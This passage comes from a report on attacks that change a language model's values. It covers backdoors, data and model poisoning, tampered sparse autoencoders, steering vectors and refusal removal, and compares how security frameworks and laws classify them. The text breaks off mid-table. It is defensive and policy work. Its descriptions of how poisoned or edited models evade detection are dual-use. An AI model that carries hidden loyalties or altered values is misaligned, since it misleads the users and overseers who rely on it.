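So about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely change this. To make half of the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of clean models, so studies with 13 or 31 are far too small.

A second test on the flagged models helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 altered models and 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so roughly 69% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two detectors that both read activations probably won't make independent mistakes, given how similar Johnston and colleagues found them. Pairing an activation-based detector with functional attribution, or with a check of where the model came from, seems more promising. Testing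 only models already under some suspicion also helps. If one in 20 of those is altered, about 71% of the first detector's alarms are real.

### What counts as normal

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data, a difficulty that better detectors would not remove.

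In one image recognition example, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in a standard set of training pictures and left the labels alone. Every picture was still plausible and correctly labelled, but the trained model leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared, so an attacker could use a hat as a trigger. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball" because of what the training pictures in that class looked like. This would be called a backdoor if an attacker had arranged it, but a detector that sees only the data and the model cannot determine whether an attacker did.

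Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort defences by the assumption they make. Some defences, such as those that use Mahalanobis distance, assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. A third group assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, although correctly labelled ones may well help. Attackers who know which detector a defender uses can adapt to it.

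Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more example changes the result. If *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with a feature after training on *k* examples that contain it, then:

strength = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

A feature is strong if one more training example containing it considerably improves the model's recognition of it. One more picture of a rare dog breed does this for that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. An attacker can poison only a small part of the data, so an effective trigger has to be strong. A natural feature that is stronger still would make an even better trigger, so the defender has reason to worry about it too. Looking for the strongest feature is therefore sensible, but it requires the training data, and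 calculating strength exactly would mean training the model a great many times. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models to illustrate strength for one simple trigger, and their practical method uses an approximation.

The problem is worse for values. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some rare requests, such as questions about nerve agents. These refusals have much the same structure as a backdoor, because a rare kind of input switches the model's behaviour. A detector that looks for strong conditional behaviour could easily flag them. A political leaning also does not show whether someone put it there on purpose, because ordinary training data can produce one by accident, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

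People agree on how an image classifier should label a horse, but a defender checking a model's values must first decide which values the developer intended and describe them in enough detail to test, including how the model should settle conflicts between them. An auditor can then check the model against that description, as Ji did with policies fixed in advance. If the model departs from it, the auditor has found an unintended value but still cannot tell whether an attacker or carelessly chosen training data caused it.

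## How security frameworks classify these attacks

Security frameworks classify attacks mainly by what the attacker had access to and what they wanted. An auditor who can't tell whether an attacker was involved therefore can't use them to classify a finding. The frameworks are more useful to an organisation that is deciding which attacks to prepare for, or that knows what happened and has to report it in terms others understand.

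### Integrity and accuracy

Computer security traditionally divides harm into three classes. Confidentiality fails when people can read something they shouldn't, integrity when somebody changes something without authorisation, and availability when a system stops working for those who need it. An attacker who copies a company's model file breaches confidentiality, one who edits it breaches integrity, and one who deletes it breaches availability.

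An attack can violate integrity in this sense without reducing accuracy. If an intruder replaces the bank account number on an invoice, every sum is still correct, but the money goes to the wrong person. Similarly, Ji's edited models answered the factual questions as well as before but abandoned promises they used to keep.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies these classes to AI in its voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The guidance uses "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker. A chatbot that someone has edited to steer customers toward one supplier fits this definition, even if everything it tells them is true.

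NIST's definition of integrity concerns behaviour, while the traditional one concerns unauthorised changes, and the two can disagree. When an attacker slips bad examples into a training set, the resulting model serves the attacker's aims, even though nobody has changed the model file since the company's own training run produced it. NIST's definition also requires somebody to have specified the intended objectives, which developers often haven't done for values.

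An attack's class depends on the attacker's aim as well as on what they alter. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under privacy as well as integrity, because a backdoor can make a model leak secrets. For generative AI they add a fourth class, misuse enablement, in which somebody circumvents the owner's restrictions on a model, such as safety training. Removing the refusals from a downloaded copy of a model is therefore misuse enablement. An intruder who makes the same edit to a model that a company serves to customers also violates the integrity of the company's system.

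### Four schemes compared

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly modifies the trained model. A fine-tuning attack can be either, depending on what the attacker controls. Slipping bad examples into a company's fine-tuning set is data poisoning, because the attacker controls only training data. The same examples would count as model poisoning if the attacker ran the fine-tuning, for instance through a public service, and so controlled the model's parameters.

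Researchers designed most model-poisoning attacks for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. With language models, the supply chain is a bigger concern, because companies build on models others have trained, and an attacker can offer one that is already poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that can withstand such poisoning "a critical open problem".

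MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One technique, "Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000), covers direct changes to weights, training on poisoned data and malicious fine-tuning. In a generative model, the change may affect only "targeted topics, concepts, or facts" (MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 release). A separate technique, AML.T0020, covers poisoned training data, so an attack that uses such data falls under both.

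"Poison AI Model" is one of four variants of a technique called "Manipulate AI Model". The others are changes to the model's architecture, malware hidden in model files and, since July 2026, changes to the logic that builds the prompt. Some model files contain a template that arranges the system prompt and the user's message before the model processes them. An attacker who alters the template can insert hidden instructions without changing any weights, so a defender who compared only the weights would miss the attack. Like the change to Grok's prompt, this attack alters the text that the model receives rather than a value representation.

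RAND, a US research organisation, uses a broader category called *Model Manipulation*, which covers attackers who alter, replace or steal a trained model and place malicious functionality in its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. Because it includes theft, the category combines breaches of confidentiality with breaches of integrity. RAND rates the attack as moderately difficult and its consequences as high. It says such attacks have become easier because open-source model repositories have grown and many users cannot verify a model's lineage.

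OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of software risks. It released the third edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media reports that the list ranks supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. According to the security company Invicti, the poisoning entry now also covers subversion of fine-tuning, and the supply chain entry covers misplaced trust in downloaded files. In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* described data poisoning as a way to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases".

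| Scheme | Main categories | Steering while the model runs | Attached components such as SAEs | Closest mention of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Data poisoning; model poisoning | No category of its own | Supply-chain model poisoning, which includes components from suppliers | "Misaligned outputs" under integrity; safety alignment under misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison AI Model; Training Data Poisoning | Closest to an operation added under Modify AI Model Architecture | A network injected into the computation, under the same entry | "Biased or unsafe behavior"; models with their alignment removed |
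| RAND | Model manipulation | Fits "execution environment" | Fits "architecture" and compromised supply-chain components | None |
| OWASP | Data and model poisoning; supply chain | No matching title among the ten | Supply chain | Biases, in the 2025 edition |

RAND's wording fits steering best, because the steering software is part of the execution environment. The ATLAS entry on architecture includes extra processing operations and "a separate adversary-defined network" injected into the computation, which fairly closely describes a tampered SAE. The entry fits steering less well, because the broader technique it belongs to concerns the model file and anything bundled with it, while a steering vector may exist only in the server's software.

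Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to traditional security taxonomies. They list control of source code and third-party libraries as an attacker capability for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, but not for generative AI. Under this approach, an intruder who takes over a server and adds a steering vector has carried out an ordinary break-in with an unusual effect. A security team that recorded only the break-in might reset the server's passwords and leave the vector in place. Classification is easier if the attacker saves the vector in the model file as a bias, because this directly changes the stored model.

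### Whether any scheme names values

None of these categories explicitly covers rewriting a model's values, though two of the schemes mention alignment. Vassilev and colleagues treat safety alignment as one of the restrictions that misuse attacks circumvent. MITRE ATLAS describes models that people have fine-tuned to remove alignment, or altered with "targeted manipulations to bypass refusal", and cites the research that linked refusal to a single direction. Such a manipulation is a clear case of editing a value representation, but ATLAS lists it under tools that attackers obtain, because the attacker uses the altered model instead of passing it to a victim. Both schemes treat alignment mainly as a restriction to remove or bypass. An attacker could also leave that restriction in place and give someone else's model a new preference.

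The wording in ATLAS has moved closer to values. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has a page that still carries an older definition of training-data attacks. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* mentions hidden vulnerabilities that a trigger activates later. The July 2026 version in ATLAS adds "biased or unsafe behavior", which can be present all the time. ATLAS also describes attackers who leave business processes looking fine but alter them to serve their own goals. (Its entry "Erode AI Model Integrity" sounds relevant but covers something else, namely feeding a model bad inputs until people lose confidence in it.)

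Because these attacks have no name of their own, an analyst who counted incidents under "Poison AI Model" could not separate those that changed a model's political leaning from those that planted a false fact about the Space Needle or lowered general performance.

### Three cases

Suppose an employee edits a chatbot's weights on a company's server so that the chatbot favours one supplier. At a second company, a contractor adds subtly wrong answers to the fine-tuning data. A third company downloads an SAE with a tampered decoder, like those Ahlers and colleagues built, and inserts it into its running model.

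| Case | NIST | ATLAS | RAND | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit on a company's server | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model | Model manipulation by an insider | Data and model poisoning |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning and Poison AI Model | No clear fit in this entry | Data and model poisoning |
| Malicious SAE file | Supply-chain model poisoning | Modify AI Model Architecture, through a supply-chain compromise | Model manipulation through a supply-chain component | Supply chain |

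The schemes are most consistent in how they classify the weight edit. However, NIST's index for generative AI lists model poisoning only as a supply-chain attack, and an employee's edit does not come from a supplier. NIST's general definition of model poisoning still fits the edit, and Vassilev and colleagues say that model poisoning applies to generative models too.

The poisoned data fits NIST's broad category better than the narrower ones. Backdoor poisoning needs a trigger, and targeted poisoning aims at particular queries. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, bad advice in the training data made a model malicious on many unrelated subjects without a trigger, so it fits neither category. RAND's entry concerns direct changes to a model's parameters or architecture, so poisoned data does not clearly belong there.

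An attack on the SAE is the hardest to classify. Vassilev and colleagues describe supply-chain attacks in which a component contains malicious code, but a tampered SAE decoder contains only altered numbers, so a malware scanner would find nothing wrong with it. The supply-chain entry in ATLAS, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Model*, describes a downloaded model that a company fine-tunes for its own use, which an SAE resembles only by analogy.

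These differences affect what a security team does next. If the team treats the SAE as malware, it will scan the file. If it treats the SAE as a supply-chain problem, it will check the publisher. If it treats the SAE as poisoning, it will test how the model behaves with the SAE inserted, which is the only one of these checks that examines the SAE's effect on the model. MITRE D3FEND should eventually help with such choices, since it links attacks to defences through the files and systems they both involve, but its entries for *Poison AI Model* and *Modify AI Model Architecture* do not yet define any such links.

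### Real attacks and demonstrations

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the catalogue by this label. Roughly, "feasible" means the technique works in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it.

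The broad technique "Manipulate AI Model" is labeled "realized", but only one of its four variants, hidden malware, has that label. The other three, which are poisoning a model, changing its architecture and changing its prompt template, are labeled "demonstrated". Someone who looked only at the broad technique could easily conclude that attackers had already been caught editing models' weights.

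Training-data poisoning is labeled "realized". Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, updated it using its conversations with users, and took it down in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, to make it misclassify that family.

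Tay comes closest to a change of values, because users changed how it spoke to people and what it endorsed. They did not need access to its weights, since Microsoft's system trained it on what they typed. Attackers cannot use this method on a chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases, although they can still try to get their text into the next round of training.

Other well-known examples, including Microsoft's Lazarus, are demonstrations. CTID (2024), a research centre at MITRE, describes another, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in an image-recognition model so that the ransomware ran automatically. They added code to the file but did not change the model's preferences. Even a case study in ATLAS may not describe an attack that took place. Trend Micro contributed one about poisoning a model's development pipeline, which it bases on a "real-world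 scenario" but presents as something a supply-chain compromise could do.

Some real incidents involve AI but no attack on a model. ATT&CK is MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its October 2026 release adds a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Such cases don't belong in a count of altered models.

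Two real cases come close to this attack, but neither involves an attacker secretly editing the value representations of a model that other people rely on. People openly remove refusals from open-weight models, and ATLAS warns that the resulting models are "ripe for abuse by cybercriminals". In May 2025, somebody changed the values that Grok expressed, but did so through its prompt.

The label "demonstrated" doesn't prove that no such attack has happened. An attacker who leaves ordinary answers unchanged is trying to avoid being catalogued, and current detection methods would miss many such edits. Incident counts are also a weak guide to risk in general. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, even though Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents.

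### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a stronger checksum, because nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash as the original. Hashes can also protect training data. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web links, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. If the publisher also supplies hashes of the original content, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest, anyone who downloads the dataset can reject any content that has changed.

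The hash itself has to come from somewhere trustworthy. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this problem by using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone:

signature = sign(private key, hash of the file)

result = verify(public key, hash of the file, signature)

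Verification succeeds only if the file has the same hash as when the publisher signed it and the signature was made with the publisher's private key. It therefore proves that the file has not changed since someone with that key signed it, but not that the model was sound at the time.

Verification detects the employee's edit to the weights if the server checks the file every time it loads it and the employee cannot sign the altered version. When the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the company signs the resulting model in good faith, and verification succeeds every time because the model hasn't changed since it was signed. The attacker who made the SAE can sign it with their own key, so a valid signature shows only which key holder published the file. A steering vector in the server's software doesn't affect the model's signature.

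Quantisation, the rounding of weights to suit cheaper hardware, creates a further gap. It produces a new file that the old signature does not cover, so whoever converts the model has to sign it again. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantises it with a standard method. The original would pass its tests and have a valid signature, but people would run the harmful version. Developers therefore need to test the converted model as well as sign it.

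### Provenance, access and checkpoints

A provenance record lists the data, code and earlier model used in each step of making a model, who ran the step, and the hash of the resulting file. Suppose the record shows that fine-tuning produced a file with hash A, and that quantising it produced a file with hash B. If the server is running a file with hash C, no recorded step produced it, and investigators know that the change happened after quantisation.

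The record has to cover the training process as well as the data. Many training programs randomly switch off some of a network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates this randomness to make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. A record that listed only the dataset would show nothing unusual. Even a complete and accurate record can describe a poisoned dataset without anyone noticing the poison. In that case, the record is mainly useful after the poison is discovered, for identifying other models that used the same data or descend from the poisoned model.

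Access control limits who can change a model. RAND lists insiders, stolen credentials, weak isolation between systems and tampered packaging among the ways attackers can gain access. A company therefore has to restrict who can alter the weights, the fine-tuning data and the serving software. Nobody who can change the weights should be able to sign the result alone, because their signature would not protect against their own edits.

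None of these measures detects a bad value that entered through approved data. To find one, developers have to test the model itself, preferably at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). They can ask each checkpoint the same questions about values and compare its activations with those of earlier checkpoints. If a disposition shifts between two checkpoints, developers can start by checking the data used between them. The shift may appear in the activations before it appears in the answers, as it did with Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent.

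Developers should also compare each checkpoint with the first, not just the previous one. Suppose an alarm goes off when a trait score moves by 0.2, and poisoned data moves it by 0.05 between consecutive checkpoints. No single step triggers the alarm, but after 20 steps the score has moved by 1. Developers can't count on later training to undo the damage, since Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived further fine-tuning and safety training.

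Because all these checks can fail, Vassilev and colleagues also advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and to limit the harm its output can do. For example, a company might require a person to approve every payment its model proposes. This works less well for a model that gives advice. If somebody has made it slightly favour one supplier or politician, people read the biased text directly, and there may be no later step at which anyone could stop the harm.

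## How the law classifies these attacks

Most computer-crime statutes long predate the ability to edit a language model, so a prosecutor has to fit the attack to older ideas such as breaking into a system or damaging it. Those statutes cover the attacker, while newer laws, some of them specific to AI, set out what the developer must protect and report. A developer may therefore have no duty to report an attack that is a serious crime, and may have to guard against one that isn't clearly a crime.

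### Breaking in

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, which protects practically every computer connected to the internet. A person commits its access offence by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, or exceeding the authorisation they have, and obtaining information by doing so. An intruder who logs in to a company's server with a stolen password and opens the model file has already done this before changing any weights. The maximum for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the intruder acted for profit, was furthering another crime or obtained information worth more than $5,000, as the weights of a commercial language model almost certainly would be.

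Employees are a harder case because the company gives them access. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) largely settled how far the access offence applies to them. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His department allowed such searches only for police work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorised access by breaking this rule, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court disagreed and adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer or a part of one, and their reasons for entering do not matter. Because Van Buren was allowed into the database, he had not exceeded his authorised access.

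Suppose a company keeps its model's weights in a folder that only ten engineers can open. Another employee who gets around the restriction has passed a closed gate, but one of the ten who alters the weights to favour a supplier has not, even if company policy clearly forbids the change.

In a footnote that the legal site Lawfare quotes, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A written rule that bars an engineer from the folder might therefore close the gate even without a technical lock. A rule about what the engineer may do once inside is much closer to the one Van Buren broke.

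### Damaging a model

The CFAA's damage offence closes most of this gap. It applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or a command to a protected computer and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The U.S. Code defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of computer systems, software or data. "Without authorisation" here describes the damage, not the access, so the offence can apply to someone who was allowed to use the computer.

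An employee with full access to a system can still be convicted of damaging it without authorisation, as the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Michael Thomas* (2017). Thomas managed computer operations at a software company called ClickMotive. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend deleting backups, disabling alerts and diverting executives' email, which cost the company more than $130,000. He argued that he had authorisation to cause damage because his job already included deleting files and taking systems offline. The court upheld his conviction because he had no permission for those particular acts, and it suggested judging permission by how people normally expect a system to be used. By the same reasoning, an engineer's general permission to fine-tune a model would not cover secretly making it favour a supplier.

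The Fifth Circuit's ruling came four years before *Van Buren* but is probably still good law, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the access offence and the Fifth Circuit had relied on the difference in wording between that offence and the damage offence. The facts were unusually easy, though. No employer wants its backups destroyed, and Thomas had entered the office with a colleague's credentials and later fled to Brazil. An engineer who adjusts a model's behaviour every week could say that the disputed edit was routine. The prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer meant to cause damage, and a provenance record showing no approval for the edit would be useful evidence.

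A defendant might also argue that a changed preference is not damage, because the models answered factual questions as accurately after Ji lowered the weight on promises as they had before. But the statutory definition concerns the integrity of data and programs, not accuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the corruption of files as an example of the technological harm it covers. An unauthorised edit to a model file fits that description fairly well, even if the model's benchmark scores stay the same. This is an inference from the courts' reasoning, since neither court was considering an AI model.

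The definition also covers changes that were hard to classify under the security frameworks. An intruder who adds a steering vector to a server's software impairs the integrity of a program or a system. An unauthorised edit to a system prompt, like the one xAI reported in May 2025, arguably impairs the integrity of data. A court could apply the same test to both without deciding whether the model itself had changed.

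Punishment depends heavily on the consequences. For a first offence of intentional damage, the U.S. Code sets a maximum of ten years if the offender caused one of six kinds of harm, including physical injury, a threat to public safety, and losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Without any of them, the maximum is one year. Losses include the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the system. If two engineers who each cost $80 an hour spend 40 hours finding and reversing an edit, the loss is:

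2 × 40 × $80 = $6,400

An attacker who hides an edit well may therefore face a longer sentence, because the victim has to spend more to find it.

Victims can also sue the attacker within two years of either the act or the discovery of the damage. The discovery date matters for hidden edits, which may go unnoticed for more than two years. The CFAA does not allow suits over negligently designed software, so customers harmed by a poorly protected model would need to sue its developer under another law.

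### Whether poisoning is damage

An attacker who poisons training data may never break into a computer or alter anyone's files. The developer collects the poisoned examples, and its own training run changes the weights. Legal scholars disagree about whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers such attacks.

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender that trains a model to judge creditworthiness and invites internet users to rate examples of behaviour from risky to risk-averse. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders and rates them all as risk-averse. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults.

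The teenagers could be seen as having planted a trojan horse in the model, or as having only done what the lender invited them to do. Calo and colleagues compare them with the gambler in *United States v. Kane*, who found that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security measure. Calo and colleagues leave open whether the CFAA applies to the teenagers, but they have no doubt that it would if the teenagers had got past a security measure and changed the model's treatment of skateboarding by hand. The same altered preference could therefore result from either a clear crime or conduct that may be lawful.

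Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, were more willing to find an offence. They discussed an experiment in which poisoned healthcare data changed the dosages of a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the poisoned examples were code and had damaged the model. They were less sure about systems designed to learn from open-ended interaction, such as Microsoft's Tay, because it is hard to say when innocuous inputs become malicious or when such a system counts as damaged.

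Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), two of whom also co-wrote the first paper, were more confident in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. They called poisoning "very likely" a form of damage and now used Tay as their standard example. They also considered a user who poisons the model behind a paid service whose terms, based on Google's, prohibit interfering with the service. They concluded that this user would commit the damage offence but probably not the access offence, as long as courts read the access offence narrowly. They predicted that the Supreme Court would adopt a narrow reading, which it did in *Van Buren*.

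The 2020 paper does not really answer the question the earlier one raised. It argues that poisoned inputs corrupt the system and so impair its integrity. But the offence requires damage without authorisation, and a company that trains on its users' feedback has authorised those users to change the model. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, permission to give feedback might not include permission to flood the system with fabricated feedback, just as Thomas's permission to delete old files did not include permission to destroy the backups. A court that followed *Kane* could still decide that the company should have designed its system better.

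Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that the access offence also covers a user who deliberately gets round a model's content restrictions with a specially written prompt. In his view, the user has passed a closed gate, and the forbidden answer is the information they obtain. By contrast, Siva Kumar and colleagues had found in 2020 that an attacker who only tricks a model with a modified input does not commit this offence.

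Kilovaty doesn't discuss poisoning, but his argument might extend to someone who disguises bad examples to get them past a fine-tuning service's filter. Much would depend on whether the filter is a "real barrier" or a "speed bump", a distinction Kilovaty cites from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Kerr thinks that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a real barrier. The argument works less well for a model's own refusals. Kilovaty describes content restrictions as hard-coded, but a language model's refusals come largely from training and are stored in the same weights as its other dispositions. A disposition to refuse is probably not a gate in the Supreme Court's sense.

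The CFAA has no exception for security research, so a broad reading could deter researchers from testing live systems for the weaknesses that attackers exploit. But if poisoning is not hacking, companies may have less reason to protect themselves against it. To address both problems, Calo and colleagues suggest clarifying and limiting the CFAA while letting the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, act against companies whose systems are too easy to trick.

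### Offences in Britain and Europe

The UK's equivalent of the damage offence is Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Article 4 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that the United States and the UK have joined, requires members to criminalise interference with data. Article 5 of EU Directive 2013/40 places much the same requirement on EU countries.

| Law | What the offender does | The effect on data or systems |
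|---|---|---|
| US damage offence | Knowingly sends a program, information, code or a command | Intentional damage to integrity or availability |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Any act in relation to a computer that the offender knows is unauthorised | Intended or reckless impairment of a computer, a program, access to data or the reliability of data |
| Budapest Convention, Article 4 | Intentional interference without right | Damage, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of data |
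| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 5 | Intentional interference without right | The same, or making data inaccessible |

The European texts apply most easily to a weight edit because they cover altering data. A prosecutor would have to show only that somebody intentionally changed the data without the right to do so, not that the edited model works less well. But countries that join the Convention may limit the offence to cases of serious harm, and the Directive lets EU members exempt minor cases.

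The British wording also suits altered values because the effects listed in section 3 include impairing the "reliability" of data. A group that relied on Ji's edited models to keep its promises would have found them unreliable. The offender only needs to intend the impairment, so someone who tampers with a model but fails to change its behaviour could still be guilty.

Poisoned web text fits these laws less easily than a weight edit does. A person who publishes false pages on their own website alters nothing on the developer's computers. The developer later alters the weights by training on those pages, and has the right to do so. A prosecutor would have to argue that the attacker altered the weights by using the developer as an unwitting instrument.

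### Resisting attacks under the EU AI Act

Whether or not the attacker commits an offence, the developer may have had a duty to stop them. The most specific duty is in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 15(5) covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but usually not ordinary chatbots.

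The article begins with a general requirement that high-risk systems withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists AI-specific attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and model poisoning. It defines model poisoning as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training". This is narrower than NIST's definition, which covers direct modification of a trained model.

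A bank might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it to assess loan applications. If an attacker had tampered with the download, the bank would have used an altered component in training, which is model poisoning under the Act. If an intruder instead edits the weights on the bank's server after training, those weights are no longer a component used in training, so the edit fits the general duty better. The same applies to a steering vector, and to a tampered sparse autoencoder that the bank inserts into the finished system.

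The bank has to guard against all of these attacks, because the list of AI-specific attacks does not limit the general duty. But a company that treated the list as complete might inspect its downloads and training data and neglect the finished model.

The word "outputs" matters for attacks on a model's values because an edited model might rank loan applicants by a new preference while its measured accuracy stays the same. Its outputs would then have changed even though its performance arguably had not. Other words narrow the duty, perhaps enough to exclude insiders. An employee may not be a "third party", and someone who uses their own login does not obviously exploit a vulnerability, unless letting one person change the weights alone counts as one. Article 15(1) may fill this gap, since it requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life, whoever the attacker is.

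These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Companies will look to a technical standard for the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened a draft, *prEN 18282*, for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date, and expect to publish the final version on 12 January 2027. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. On that schedule, companies would have less than eleven months between publication and the first deadline.

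The draft repeats the Act's narrow description of model poisoning. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control this and each of the other listed attacks. It also has clauses on threats to generative models and on testing a system's resistance to poisoning. It does not cover conventional server and network security, which Vassilev and colleagues at NIST also left out, so a company would also need other standards to protect a finished model file from an intruder.

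If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows a company to use another measure and justify it in its documentation. Companies may often need this exception for detection, because the draft cannot require a method that nobody has. Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a secret loyalty until they knew whom it served.

### The most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These rules have applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system, so a frontier chatbot that falls outside Article 15 can still come under Article 55.

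A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can comply. Its security commitment focuses on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It covers an attack in which an intruder edits the weights, but only because the intruder gained unauthorised access. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, explicitly addresses unauthorised modification of model weights. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased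 weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company. The requirement therefore clearly covers employees, whom the EU's term "third parties" may leave out.

SB 53's reporting duty is much narrower. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder makes a frontier model favour one supplier, the developer does not have to report it under this part of the definition, even if customers lose a lot of money. If the intruder instead makes the model give subtly wrong medical advice and a patient is injured as a result, the developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

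An incident also qualifies if it causes harm by realising a catastrophic risk, but this must be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The requirement that the modification result in an injury suits sudden failures better than altered values. A model edited to be slightly more careless about safety might give millions of people slightly worse advice. Some of them would probably come to harm, but it could be impossible to show that the edit caused any particular injury. The law also fits run-time steering poorly, because AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a weight as a parameter that training adjusts. A steering vector in the server's software changes none of these parameters, so adding one does not modify the weights. The developer would have to report the attack, if at all, on another ground, such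 as unauthorised access to the weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also defined incidents more broadly, including unauthorised access to a model's weights if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

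### Five cases

The table shows how these laws apply to five attacks. The AI Act column is for models that are part of a high-risk system, and the last column is for frontier models under SB 53.

| Case | US access offence | US damage offence | Duty under Article 15(5) | Reportable in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits a company's weights | Yes | Yes | General duty to resist altered outputs | Only after death or injury |
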